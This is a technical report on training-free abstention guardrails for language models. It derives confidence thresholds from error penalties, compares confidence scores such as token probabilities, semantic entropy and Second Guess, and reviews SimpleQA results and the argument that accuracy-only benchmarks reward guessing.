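# Abstention guardrails for language models without retraining: error penalties and confidence thresholds

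## How an error penalty becomes a rule for abstaining

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It nearly always answers factual questions, and its false answers read as fluently as its true ones. An abstention guardrail is a prompt, rule or program around the model that replaces answers likely to be wrong with "I don't know" or a similar reply.

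Research on models that can decline to predict dates back to 1970, according to Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. They cite medical diagnosis and engineering as fields where a wrong prediction can do serious damage, and note that a human expert can take over the doubtful cases.

### Where the guardrail sits

Hendrickx and colleagues divide a system that can abstain into a predictor, which produces the answer, and a rejector, which determines whether to accept it. The rejector can run before the predictor and filter questions. This saves computation, but the rejector often misses mistakes because it doesn't have the answer to check. It can also run after the predictor and use its output. Alternatively, a single model can do both jobs, with "no answer" as a possible output.

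Most guardrails for language models act after the model has drafted a candidate answer. Code outside the model gives the answer a confidence score, which is any number that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and shows the answer if the score clears a threshold. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) places the problem at the same step. It treats a hallucination, meaning a claim without support in the evidence, as a classification error at the boundary between model and user, in which the system passes on text that it should have held back.

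A prompt can also serve as the guardrail if it includes an instruction to decline when unsure or a stated penalty for errors. The same model then writes the answer and decides whether to give it, and nothing outside the model enforces the instruction.

A guardrail is training-free if it leaves the answering model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, unchanged. This excludes fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know", but a training-free guardrail can still use data. Choosing a threshold may require a set of questions with known answers, and some confidence scores come from a small model fitted for the purpose. For example, *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits a logistic regression on the language model's internal activations at the end of its answer, using answers already marked right or wrong. This method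 needs labelled data, a new fit whenever the language model changes, and access to activations that many commercial services do not expose.

### Reasons for declining

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention broadly as any refusal to answer and groups the reasons for it by whether they come from the query, the model's knowledge or human values.

A model may have reason to abstain when a question has no supported answer, because the question is ambiguous, it asks for something nobody could know, or the documents supplied with it lack the answer or contradict each other. It may also have reason to abstain when a correct answer exists but the model is likely to miss it, or when the request is harmful and answering would endanger someone or invade their privacy.

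An error penalty addresses cases where an answer exists but the model may get it wrong. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, call abstaining in this case epistemic abstention, and they restrict their experiments to questions with verifiable answers to separate it from safety refusals and unanswerable questions. A penalty is not enough for unsupported questions, because a model can repeat an invented answer with high confidence, and a guardrail can detect this only by comparing the answer with the evidence. Confidence is mostly irrelevant to harmful requests, because correct instructions for making a poison are worse than incorrect ones. Refusals of harmful requests have their own literature, and this report covers them only briefly.

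A guardrail against wrong answers is a classifier that decides whether to show or withhold each candidate answer. It can fail by showing a wrong answer or by withholding a right one, which is a false refusal. Withholding everything would prevent the first failure and withholding nothing would prevent the second, so someone has to decide how many correct answers are worth losing to stop one wrong one. The error penalty is a way to express that decision.

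### From penalty to threshold

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points, and an abstention earn 0. Suppose the candidate answer is correct with probability p. Showing it earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

p − (1 − p)L.

Withholding it earns 0 for certain. Showing the answer is therefore better when

p − (1 − p)L > 0,

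which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, and so to

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold t. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression, writing λ for the penalty, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* When p equals t, showing the answer and withholding it earn the same.

The rule is equivalent to showing an answer only when its odds of being correct, p/(1 − p), are greater than L. At L = 3, an answer is worth showing if answers like it are right more than three times for every time they are wrong. L = 9 gives a threshold of 0.9 and L = 99 gives 0.99, so thresholds close to 1 correspond to very large penalties. L = 0 gives a threshold of 0, so tests that count only correct answers reward guessing.

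The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimum rule for rejecting uncertain cases in pattern recognition. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) credits Chow with both the cost-based model and the proof of which strategy is optimal under it. Chow's version counts losses instead of points. An error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and a correct answer has no loss. The system should reject when its best guess has a probability of at most 1 − c. A rejection loss of 0.25 is equivalent to L = 3.

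### Other ways of handing out the points

Papers on language models use several scoring schemes, and they look more different than they are. Let a correct answer earn α, a wrong one lose β, and an abstention earn γ. Showing the answer earns αp − β(1 − p) on average. This exceeds γ when

p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

If γ is as large as α, the threshold reaches 1 and no answer is worth giving. Adding the same amount to all three payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the threshold. Any scheme with γ below α can therefore be reduced to a single penalty, L = (β + γ)/(α − γ).

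Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, uses a scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed for prompts, in which abstaining earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scales the points so that the expected gain from answering is p minus the threshold. *TIAR* (2026), a study of training models to abstain, starts from rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and notes that these fix the threshold at 0.5 however difficult the questions are. Zong and colleagues state corresponding rewards of +1, −1 and +0.4 in their main prompt.

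| Scheme | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Equivalent L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | −L | 0 | L/(1 + L) | L |
| Moon | 1 | 0 | t | t | t/(1 − t) |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 1 − t | −t | 0 | t | t/(1 − t) |
| *TIAR* (starting point) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Zong and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.33 |
| Chow's rule | 0 | −1 | −c | 1 − c | (1 − c)/c |

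The best decisions are the same under schemes with the same threshold, but the scores must be converted before they can be compared. At t = 0.75, a system that always abstains scores 0 under a penalty of 3, but 0.75 per question when abstentions earn t. Moon points out that the second scheme also multiplies the gap between any other system and that baseline by 1 − t. The same result can therefore look dramatic on the first scale and minor on the second.

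The payoff γ depends on what happens after the model abstains. Wen and colleagues recommend treating abstention as a step towards asking the user for more information or retrieving more documents. If an abstention instead sends the question to a specialist whose time is valued at 0.2 points, γ is −0.2, and with α = 1 and β = 3 the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.7. If the follow-up usually produces a good answer with little extra work, γ is positive and the threshold rises.

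### When errors differ in seriousness

Chow treated all errors alike, as Franc and colleagues note, and later authors extended the rule to losses that depend on the error. This matters because errors on the same topic can have very different consequences. For example, a wrong dose for a drug can injure someone, while a wrong approval year almost certainly can't.

Suppose an answer is correct with probability 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is split evenly between a trivial slip with penalty 1 and a dangerous mistake with penalty 9. The expected score is 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = −0.2, so the guardrail should withhold the answer. With a flat penalty of 3, the expected score would be 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and the guardrail would show it. If the dangerous mistake instead has probability 0.02 and the trivial slip 0.18, the expected score under the original penalties is 0.8 − 0.18 × 1 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.44,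 so the guardrail should show the answer. The probability of being correct is 0.8 in both cases, so a threshold on that probability alone cannot distinguish them.

Wang and colleagues and Moon both apply one penalty to every wrong answer in a given prompt, which is reasonable for quiz questions but less so for a medical product. A simple remedy is to vary the penalty L with the question, setting it higher for dosing than for dates. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in this form, with a rejection cost that depends on the individual case. For cases where nobody can put numbers on the costs, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes limiting how often the classifier may reject.

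### Four answers

Suppose four candidate answers have true probabilities of being correct of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. At L = 3, their expected scores, given by 4p − 3, are 0.8, 0.2, −0.6 and −1.8 points. Showing all four gives an expected total of −1.4. The threshold is 0.75, so the rule keeps the answers at 0.95 and 0.8 and withholds the others, for an expected total of +1.0.

| L | Threshold | Answers shown | Expected share wrong among those shown | Total, following the rule | Total, showing all four |
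|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 34% | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 22% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 12.5% | 1.0 | −1.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 5% | 0.5 | −9.5 |

These figures assume perfect knowledge of the probabilities, yet the rule still shows some wrong answers and withholds some correct ones. At L = 3, one in eight shown answers is wrong on average, and the rule withholds the answer at 0.6, which is more likely to be right than wrong. The expected number of correct answers across the four is 2.65. The guardrail withholds 0.9 of these at L = 3 and 1.7, or most of them, at L = 9.

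Now suppose the 0.6 answer gets a confidence score of 0.9. At L = 3 the answer clears the threshold, and the expected total falls from 1.0 to 0.4, though the total calculated from the confidence scores would be 1.6. Wang and colleagues give the regret of a wrong decision as (1 + L) × |p − t|, which here is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6, the size of the loss. They use the model's stated confidence for p, whereas this example uses the true probability.

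The same misreport is harmless at L = 1, because 0.6 is already above the threshold of 0.5. At L = 9, a reported 0.9 is exactly at the threshold, and a report of 0.91 would lose 3 points on average. Overconfidence does more harm as the penalty rises, which is when people most want a guardrail.

An error in the confidence score matters only if it moves the answer across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2 only requires knowing whether the probability exceeds 0.8, not whether it also exceeds 0.88 or 0.96. But the rule is optimal only if the estimates fall on the correct side of the threshold. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections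 when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data. For language models, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model's confidence matches its true chance of success.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is well calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are correct, so about 90% of answers scored 0.9 are right. The threshold t = L/(1 + L) is derived from real gains and losses, so comparing a score with it assumes that the score is calibrated.

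A calibrated score can still be useless for choosing among answers. A score that assigned 0.66 to each of the four answers would be calibrated, since their average probability is about 0.66, but at L = 3 the guardrail would withhold all four and earn 0.

The score must also put the answers in the right order. Franc and colleagues prove that a score with the correct ordering is sufficient to build an optimal selection rule, given a suitable threshold. So if a model overstates its confidence on all four answers but keeps their order, say at 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.92 recovers the full 1.0 points. The single misreport in the example can't be fixed this way, because it puts the 0.6 answer above the 0.8 answer, and no threshold can then show the better one without the worse one. The best remaining choice at L = 3 is to show only the 0.95 answer, for 0.8 points.

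### Counting what a guardrail does

Consider 100 questions, all of them answerable. The model has a correct candidate answer for 60 and a wrong one for 40, and a guardrail withholds half of the candidates:

| | Candidate correct | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Withheld | 15 (false refusals) | 35 (correct abstentions) | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer, here 50%. Selective risk is the share of shown answers that are wrong, here 5 out of 50, or 10%, compared with 40% without the guardrail. A correct abstention withholds an answer that would have been wrong or that the evidence does not support. The guardrail makes 35 of these, but it also withholds 15 correct answers, a quarter of what the model had right. It avoids 35L points of penalty and gives up 15 points of reward, so it raises the total score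 when L exceeds about 0.43.

Zong and colleagues summarise such a table with two shares. The error capture rate is the share of wrong candidates withheld (35 of 40, or 87.5%), and correct answer retention is the share of right candidates shown (45 of 60, or 75%). In medical testing terms, these are the sensitivity and specificity of the decision to abstain. Their sum minus 1, here 0.625, is 1 for a perfect guardrail and 0 for one whose abstentions are unrelated to correctness. This combined figure is useful because either share alone can be misleading. For example, Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct captured every error on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, when it was explicitly told to say "I don't know" if uncertain. But it answered only 0.2% of the questions and kept 0.6% of its correct answers, so its combined figure was 0.006.

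Filling in the bottom row of the table takes extra work because a withheld answer can't be graded. Zong and colleagues let the model abstain, then make it give its best guess after each abstention and grade that guess. Many evaluations skip this step. Wen and colleagues base their table of counts on labels that mark whether a system should abstain on each question. If the labels record only whether a question is answerable, all 50 abstentions above count as excessive, including the 35 that prevented an error. A reported over-abstention rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the labels record.

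Withholding answers to a random half of the 100 questions would cut the number of wrong answers shown from 40 to about 20, but selective risk would stay at 40% and half of the correct answers would be lost. Zhang and colleagues use this to argue against judging a system by its overall rate of wrong answers. In their second example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it also gives correct answers to fewer than 5%, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at selecting which questions to decline, since the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions on which its confidence was highest.

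A fair comparison of the two requires matched coverage, meaning that both answer the same share of questions. This is easy to arrange for a guardrail with an adjustable threshold. Raising the threshold step by step and recording coverage and selective risk each time traces a risk–coverage curve. The four answers from the earlier example give a curve with a risk of 34% at full coverage, 22% at three quarters, 12.5% at half and 5% at a quarter. A better confidence score gives a lower curve, and the area under the curve summarizes it in one number.

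An operator who cannot name a penalty can choose a point on the curve instead. Franc and colleagues analyse two ways to do this. The operator can fix the highest acceptable selective risk and answer as many questions as possible, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and make as few errors as possible. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's penalty-based rule, which is to accept the cases with the lowest risk up to a cut-off and, where necessary, decide at random whether to accept those exactly at the cut-off.

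## Confidence scores available from a fixed model

The threshold rule needs p, the probability that a candidate answer is correct, but no language model outputs p directly. A guardrail has to estimate it from the text the model writes, the probabilities the model assigns to that text, or the activations inside the network. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators often have only the text, because proprietary services hide the rest.

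| Score | Access needed | Calls to the model | Labelled answers needed to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 1 | No |
| Average token probability | Token probabilities | 1 | No |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | 2 or more | No |
| P(IK) | Text or activations | 1 before answering | Only in the trained version |
| Agreement | Text | Often 5 to 10 | No |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus a small model to compare meanings | Often 5 to 10 | No |
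| Probe | Activations | 1 | Yes |
| Second Guess | Text | 2 | No |

### Scores from a single answer

The easiest score to get is stated confidence. The prompt asks the model to add a number to its answer, such as "85%", and code extracts it. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes a probability printed as text from one calculated from the model's token probabilities. The two can differ, so a model may print "95%" after an answer to which it assigned a low probability. If the model prints only a few different values, many answers get the same score and no threshold can separate them.

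Token probabilities come from the generation process itself. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to each one it writes. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, average the logarithms of these probabilities over an answer of m tokens:

s = (1/m) × Σ log p(token i | question, earlier tokens).

For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the mean token log-probability s is −0.34, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.71. The probability of the whole sequence is the product, 0.36. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they are long. But both numbers describe one particular wording, so neither is the probability that the answer is true. For example, the model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", although they mean the same thing.

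Asaria and colleagues tested the average on 700 trivia questions with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.86. It rose with size among the Llama models, but the largest Qwen3 model had the lowest value of the six.

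P(True) requires a second call to the model, with a prompt that contains the question and the model's own answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "True". In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) use a version in which the model first samples several candidate answers, and the prompt includes up to 20 labelled examples where they fit. They credit the method to Kadavath and colleagues (2022).

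Without token probabilities, a guardrail can use only the model's yes-or-no verdict on its own answer. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) included this method as a baseline. Its usefulness depended heavily on the model. Mistral-7B accepted 399 of its 400 answers, of which 172 were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 271 of 400, which cut its wrong answers from 155 to 89 but also its correct ones from 245 to 182.

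P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly. As with any rejector that runs before the model answers, there is no answer to check. A prompt can ask for this estimate without changing the model, but the original version isn't training-free, because Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model.

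A probe, such as the logistic regression that Zhang and colleagues fit, gets a similar estimate while leaving the weights alone. It takes the vector of activations h at a chosen point in the network and computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w and b come from labelled answers. Once fitted, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer. Vipulanandan and colleagues describe a probe of this kind as strong on questions like those in its training data and poor on others.

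### Agreement and semantic entropy

Repeated sampling needs only the model's text output. The guardrail asks the same question several times with some randomness in generation, and the agreement score is the share of samples that give the candidate answer. Ten samples give a rough estimate. If the model gives an answer 75% of the time in the long run, the share in ten samples has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so scores of 0.7 and 0.8 are hard to tell apart.

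Free-text answers need grouping by meaning before anyone can count them. The usual method relies on entailment: a small language model checks whether each answer implies the other, and two answers belong together if the implication holds both ways. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. If group k holds a share p_k of the samples, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

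The entropy of the sampled answers is 0 when all samples agree and log N when all N samples differ. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, divides this entropy by log N to get a score between 0 and 1.

In a small example, Vipulanandan and colleagues asked a model "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" ten times and got six different answers.

| Meaning | Samples | Share by count | Share by summed probability |
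|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 5 | 0.5 | 0.888 |
| Iraq | 1 | 0.1 | 0.037 |
| Kuwait | 1 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| Iran | 1 | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| Russia | 1 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Qatar | 1 | 0.1 | 0.007 |

With logarithms to base 10, the counts give an entropy of 0.5 × 0.301 + 5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.65. Since log 10 = 1, this is also the normalised score. The last column uses token probabilities instead of counts. Each sample contributes the probability of its full text, and the totals are rescaled to add up to 1. The entropy falls to 0.22.

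The choice of score can change whether a guardrail accepts an answer. "Saudi Arabia" has a share of 0.5 by count and 0.89 by summed probability, while the model's raw probability for the text is 0.58. The summed share is higher because an answer drawn five times contributes its probability five times. At L = 3, only the summed share clears the threshold of 0.75.

In their example, Vipulanandan and colleagues class Qatar as a hallucination, but Qatar and Kuwait are both formal US allies outside NATO. Real questions can also have several good answers, so samples can disagree even when each is correct. A guardrail that treats all disagreement as ignorance will wrongly refuse some of these questions.

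Entropy also differs from p because it can change while the leading answer's share stays the same. If ten samples split five to five between two answers, the entropy is 0.30, less than half the value in the example, but the leading answer's share is still 0.5. The penalty rule depends on the chance that the answer shown is right, and the spread of the remaining samples is at best indirect evidence of that.

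### Answers the samples missed

Ten samples may miss meanings that the model would produce on an eleventh try. The standard correction is the Good–Turing estimate, which takes the share of samples whose meaning appeared exactly once as the probability that the next sample will be new. Here that is 5 out of 10. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives the matching estimate of the number of meanings,

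K × N / (N − n₁),

where K is the number of meanings seen, N the number of samples and n₁ the number of meanings seen once. This gives 6 × 10 / 5 = 12, twice the number observed. A stabilised formula that Pan and colleagues use gives about 8.5.

These numbers are unreliable. Taken at face value, the raw probabilities of the six answers in the example add up to 0.94, which leaves 0.06 for everything unseen, not 0.5. The Good–Turing estimate can also need a lot of data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the estimate to facts in training data, gives a bound on its error. At 95% confidence, the margin for ten samples is larger than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, and for 1,000 samples it is still about 0.16.

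Pan and colleagues estimate the number of meanings among a model's answers by combining a Good–Turing estimate with a measure of how similar the answers are. With five samples per question, their estimate differed from the number found in 100 samples by 2.9 meanings on average, compared with 4.2 for a plain count. The method improved detection of wrong answers much less, with an average AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.67 for plain entropy. With ten samples, plain entropy was slightly ahead, at 0.70 to 0.69. A better count of meanings therefore doesn't guarantee a better guardrail, and taking more samples may be a simpler remedy. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) adds calls only until the entropy estimate is good enough, so easy questions can use fewer calls than hard ones.

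### The University of Miami method

In September 2026, Tech Xplore reported on a University of Miami method for helping a model recognise unreliable answers. The method examines how stable the model's word probabilities remain under small changes, and the team tested it in 116 experiments, according to Finance.ua's *Вчені розробили метод, який може навчити ШІ казати «я не знаю»*, a Ukrainian summary of that report. The primary paper, by Vipulanandan and colleagues, all at Miami, also reports 116 experiments on the same model families.

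The method takes the sequence probabilities of sampled answers, turns them into a smooth curve, and treats the curve as one state of a simulated quantum system. It then uses perturbation theory, a standard technique from physics, to calculate how much the system's states would shift under a slight disturbance. A large shift marks a probability as unstable. The disturbance is purely mathematical, so the method doesn't require rewording the prompt, changing the network or using a quantum computer.

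Next, the method replaces each probability p with an adjusted value q that maximises

−log(q² + (1 − q)²) − (w/u) × KL(q‖p).

Here u is the instability, w is a fixed weight, and KL measures how far q has moved from p. The first term is largest at q = 0.5. When a probability is stable, u is small and moving q away from p is penalized heavily, so q stays close to p. Unstable probabilities move towards 0.5. The method then groups the answers by meaning and computes the quadratic Rényi entropy, −log Σ p_k².

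The final score for the oil question is 0.13, compared with 0.22 for ordinary semantic entropy. The drop comes from the switch to Rényi entropy, which never exceeds ordinary entropy on the same shares, though Vipulanandan and colleagues attribute it to their handling of uncertainty. Rényi entropy on the unadjusted shares is 0.10, so their adjustment raised the score. Saudi Arabia's probability also falls from 0.888 to 0.859 in their table, although they write that it rose.

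Vipulanandan and colleagues tested their confidence score on eight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, at three levels of numerical precision, using four sets of trivia, reading and arithmetic questions. They report that it beat the alternatives, including P(True) and a probe, in most pairwise comparisons. A win rate doesn't measure the size of the advantage, so it can't be converted into errors stopped or correct answers lost. They also found scores between 0.25 and 0.75 especially volatile and advise against relying on a single cut-off in that range. The method needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial services.

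Finance.ua also reports that the team statistically estimated answers the model could have given but did not, though it doesn't name the estimator. Pan and colleagues, a separate group in Shenzhen, use Good–Turing for this purpose.

### Second Guess

Second Guess, a method by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, gets a confidence signal from two model calls without using probabilities. It asks a multiple-choice question with four options, then asks it again with "I don't know" inserted at a random position as a fifth. The guardrail shows the answer if the model picks the same one both times and abstains if the choice changes, even to another substantive answer.

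They tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four datasets, without letting the models reason step by step. Adding up their counts for the models before any fine-tuning gives 1,600 answers:

| Dataset | Wrong answers stopped | Correct answers lost | Shown answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 32 of 86 | 24 of 314 | 290 of 344 (84%) |
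| QASC (combining science facts) | 41 of 125 | 25 of 275 | 250 of 334 (75%) |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 101 of 184 | 38 of 216 | 178 of 261 (68%) |
| SuperGPQA (graduate level) | 148 of 249 | 62 of 151 | 89 of 190 (47%) |
| All | 322 of 644 | 149 of 956 | 807 of 1,129 (71%) |

The method withheld half of the wrong answers and 16% of the correct ones. Coverage fell to 71%, and selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, fell from 40% to 29%. The method abstained when the model's answer changed, which happened in 471 cases. The model chose "I don't know" in only 32 of these and switched to a different substantive option in the other 439. Adding the new option also shifts the positions of the others, so reordering the original four might work as well, but Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not test this.

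The main measure, composite risk, is the number of wrong answers shown plus the number of correct answers withheld, divided by the number of questions. Second Guess lowered it from 40.3% to 29.4%. The best baseline, the yes-or-no self-check, scored 32.6%, but its reported composite risk equals its error rate for every model and dataset, so the figure seems to omit correct answers withheld. On CommonsenseQA, for example, Llama's self-check has a reported composite risk of 9%, although the number of correct answers shown dropped from 80 to 58. Counting those 22 answers would raise the figure to 31%. The advantage of Second Guess over this baseline is therefore probably larger than reported.

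Second Guess's advantage over a threshold on token entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's token probabilities are, is less certain. The entropy threshold had a composite risk of 36.6% but answered 87% of the questions, compared with 71% for Second Guess. A stricter cut-off would have stopped more errors, and there is no comparison of the two methods at equal coverage. The gains from Second Guess also shrink as models improve. It did not reduce composite risk for Qwen3-4B, which already answered 86% of CommonsenseQA correctly. The results are therefore weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

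### Turning a score into a probability

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score with a high AUROC can still fail at a fixed threshold. Recalibration repairs this by using labelled answers to find out how often each score level is right. Suppose someone grades 40 answers for which the model stated one of four confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Correct | Recalibrated p | Decision at L = 3 |
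|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | Show |
| 0.95 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | Show |
| 0.90 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | Withhold |
| 0.80 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | Withhold |

AUROC is 0.81 both before and after recalibration, in the range that Asaria and colleagues found for token probabilities. But all four stated confidence values exceed the threshold of 0.75, so with the raw score all 40 answers are shown, 24 correct and 16 wrong, for 24 − 3 × 16 = −24 points. With the recalibrated score only the top two groups are shown, with 17 correct answers and 3 wrong, for 17 − 3 × 3 = +8 points.

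Forty labels can reveal gross overconfidence but are too few to set a precise cut-off. Eight correct out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy between about 44% and 97%, so answers in the second group may be too unreliable to show. For a continuous score s, such as average log-probability or entropy, a common alternative is to fit a curve for the probability of a correct answer, p = 1/(1 + exp(−(as + b))), which requires estimating only a and b from the labels.

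A recalibrated score also depends on the questions used to fit it. In Second Guess, an unchanged answer is right 84% of the time on CommonsenseQA but 47% of the time on SuperGPQA. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, showing every unchanged answer in the study earns 807 − 3 × 322 = −159 points. That is better than the −976 earned with no guardrail, but worse than the 0 earned by always abstaining. Showing unchanged answers only on CommonsenseQA, the one dataset where they exceed the break-even accuracy of 75%, earns +128. An operator who calibrated on CommonsenseQA and then received graduate-level questions like those in SuperGPQA would show answers that are wrong more often than right.

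### Errors that the model repeats

All of these scores come from the same model, so they can all indicate high confidence in an error the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned a wrong date for a treaty and gives it in all ten samples. Agreement is 1, semantic entropy is 0, and the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of unseen answers is 0. The tokens probably have high probability too, and the model may well confirm the date when asked to check it. Vipulanandan and colleagues distinguish such learned misconceptions from confabulations, which change arbitrarily with the random seed or the wording of the prompt and which semantic entropy is designed to catch.

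Repeated errors are common in recent tests on small models. In Second Guess, 322 of 644 wrong answers were repeated. The share was 41% on SuperGPQA, but 63% on CommonsenseQA and 67% on QASC, which are easier and had fewer errors. Some of these repeats are due to chance, because a model choosing at random among five options would repeat its answer one time in five. More calls would reveal some of these chance repeats.

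Asaria and colleagues found the same problem in token probabilities. Wrong answers made up 39% of all items, and nearly all of them (36% of all items) had confidence too high for the score to flag. These figures depend on the cut-off, since a stricter one would catch more errors but withhold more correct answers. They also come from trivia questions, often about obscure entities, on which the untrained models were wrong 45% to 76% of the time.

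When a model gives the same answer every time a prompt is resubmitted, recalibration can lower the confidence score from 1 to, say, 0.8 to account for repeated errors on average. It can't separate those errors from facts the model knows, because both get the same score. Separating them requires information from outside the model, such as documents to check the answer against or the answers of other models. The MIT Jameel Clinic notes that resubmitting a prompt measures self-confidence, and that even an impressive model can be confidently wrong. MIT News describes a method that compares a model's answer with those of similar models and combines the disagreement with a self-consistency score. The combination outperformed other measures on ten tasks, including question answering and mathematical reasoning. It requires calls to several models, and models trained on similar text may still make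 the same mistake.

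## Stated penalties and a two-answer check on SimpleQA

The smallest possible agreement check consists of asking a model the same question twice. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested one on four commercial models, combining it with prompts that state how wrong answers are scored. *Nature* published the paper in April 2026. A first version, titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, appeared in September 2025. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. They mainly argue that most tests reward guessing, so a guardrail that stops errors tends to lower the score that developers use to choose between models.

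### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, which corresponds to L = 0, so a guess with any chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this result, showing that whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer, abstaining never has the highest expected score. The proof assumes a finite list of plausible responses, at least one of which is correct. Their probabilities of being correct therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a positive probability of being correct and beats abstaining.

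Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), which introduced the test, grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and describes an ideal model as one that skips questions it is unsure of. Developers still often report only accuracy.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score at L = 1 |
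|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −0.55 |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −0.59 |

With only the question in the prompt, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models are prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. Its accuracy rises by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9, so only about 9% of the added answers were right. Abstaining on those questions gives a higher score whenever the penalty L for a wrong answer is above about 0.1.

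Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade chat replies out of 10. Its instructions give an unhelpful reply 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations 5 or 6, so inventing an answer can still score higher than abstaining. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but this doesn't make up for the missing credit for abstaining, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error.

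They conclude from this that adding more hallucination tests will achieve little as long as the main tests reward guessing. That seems plausible, but it depends on how strongly developers optimise for leaderboards, which their experiment doesn't measure.

### Generating errors and judging errors

Test scores may explain why wrong answers persist, but Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of these errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They show that a model can make errors after pretraining even if its training text contained none. Their proof links generating valid text to the apparently easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

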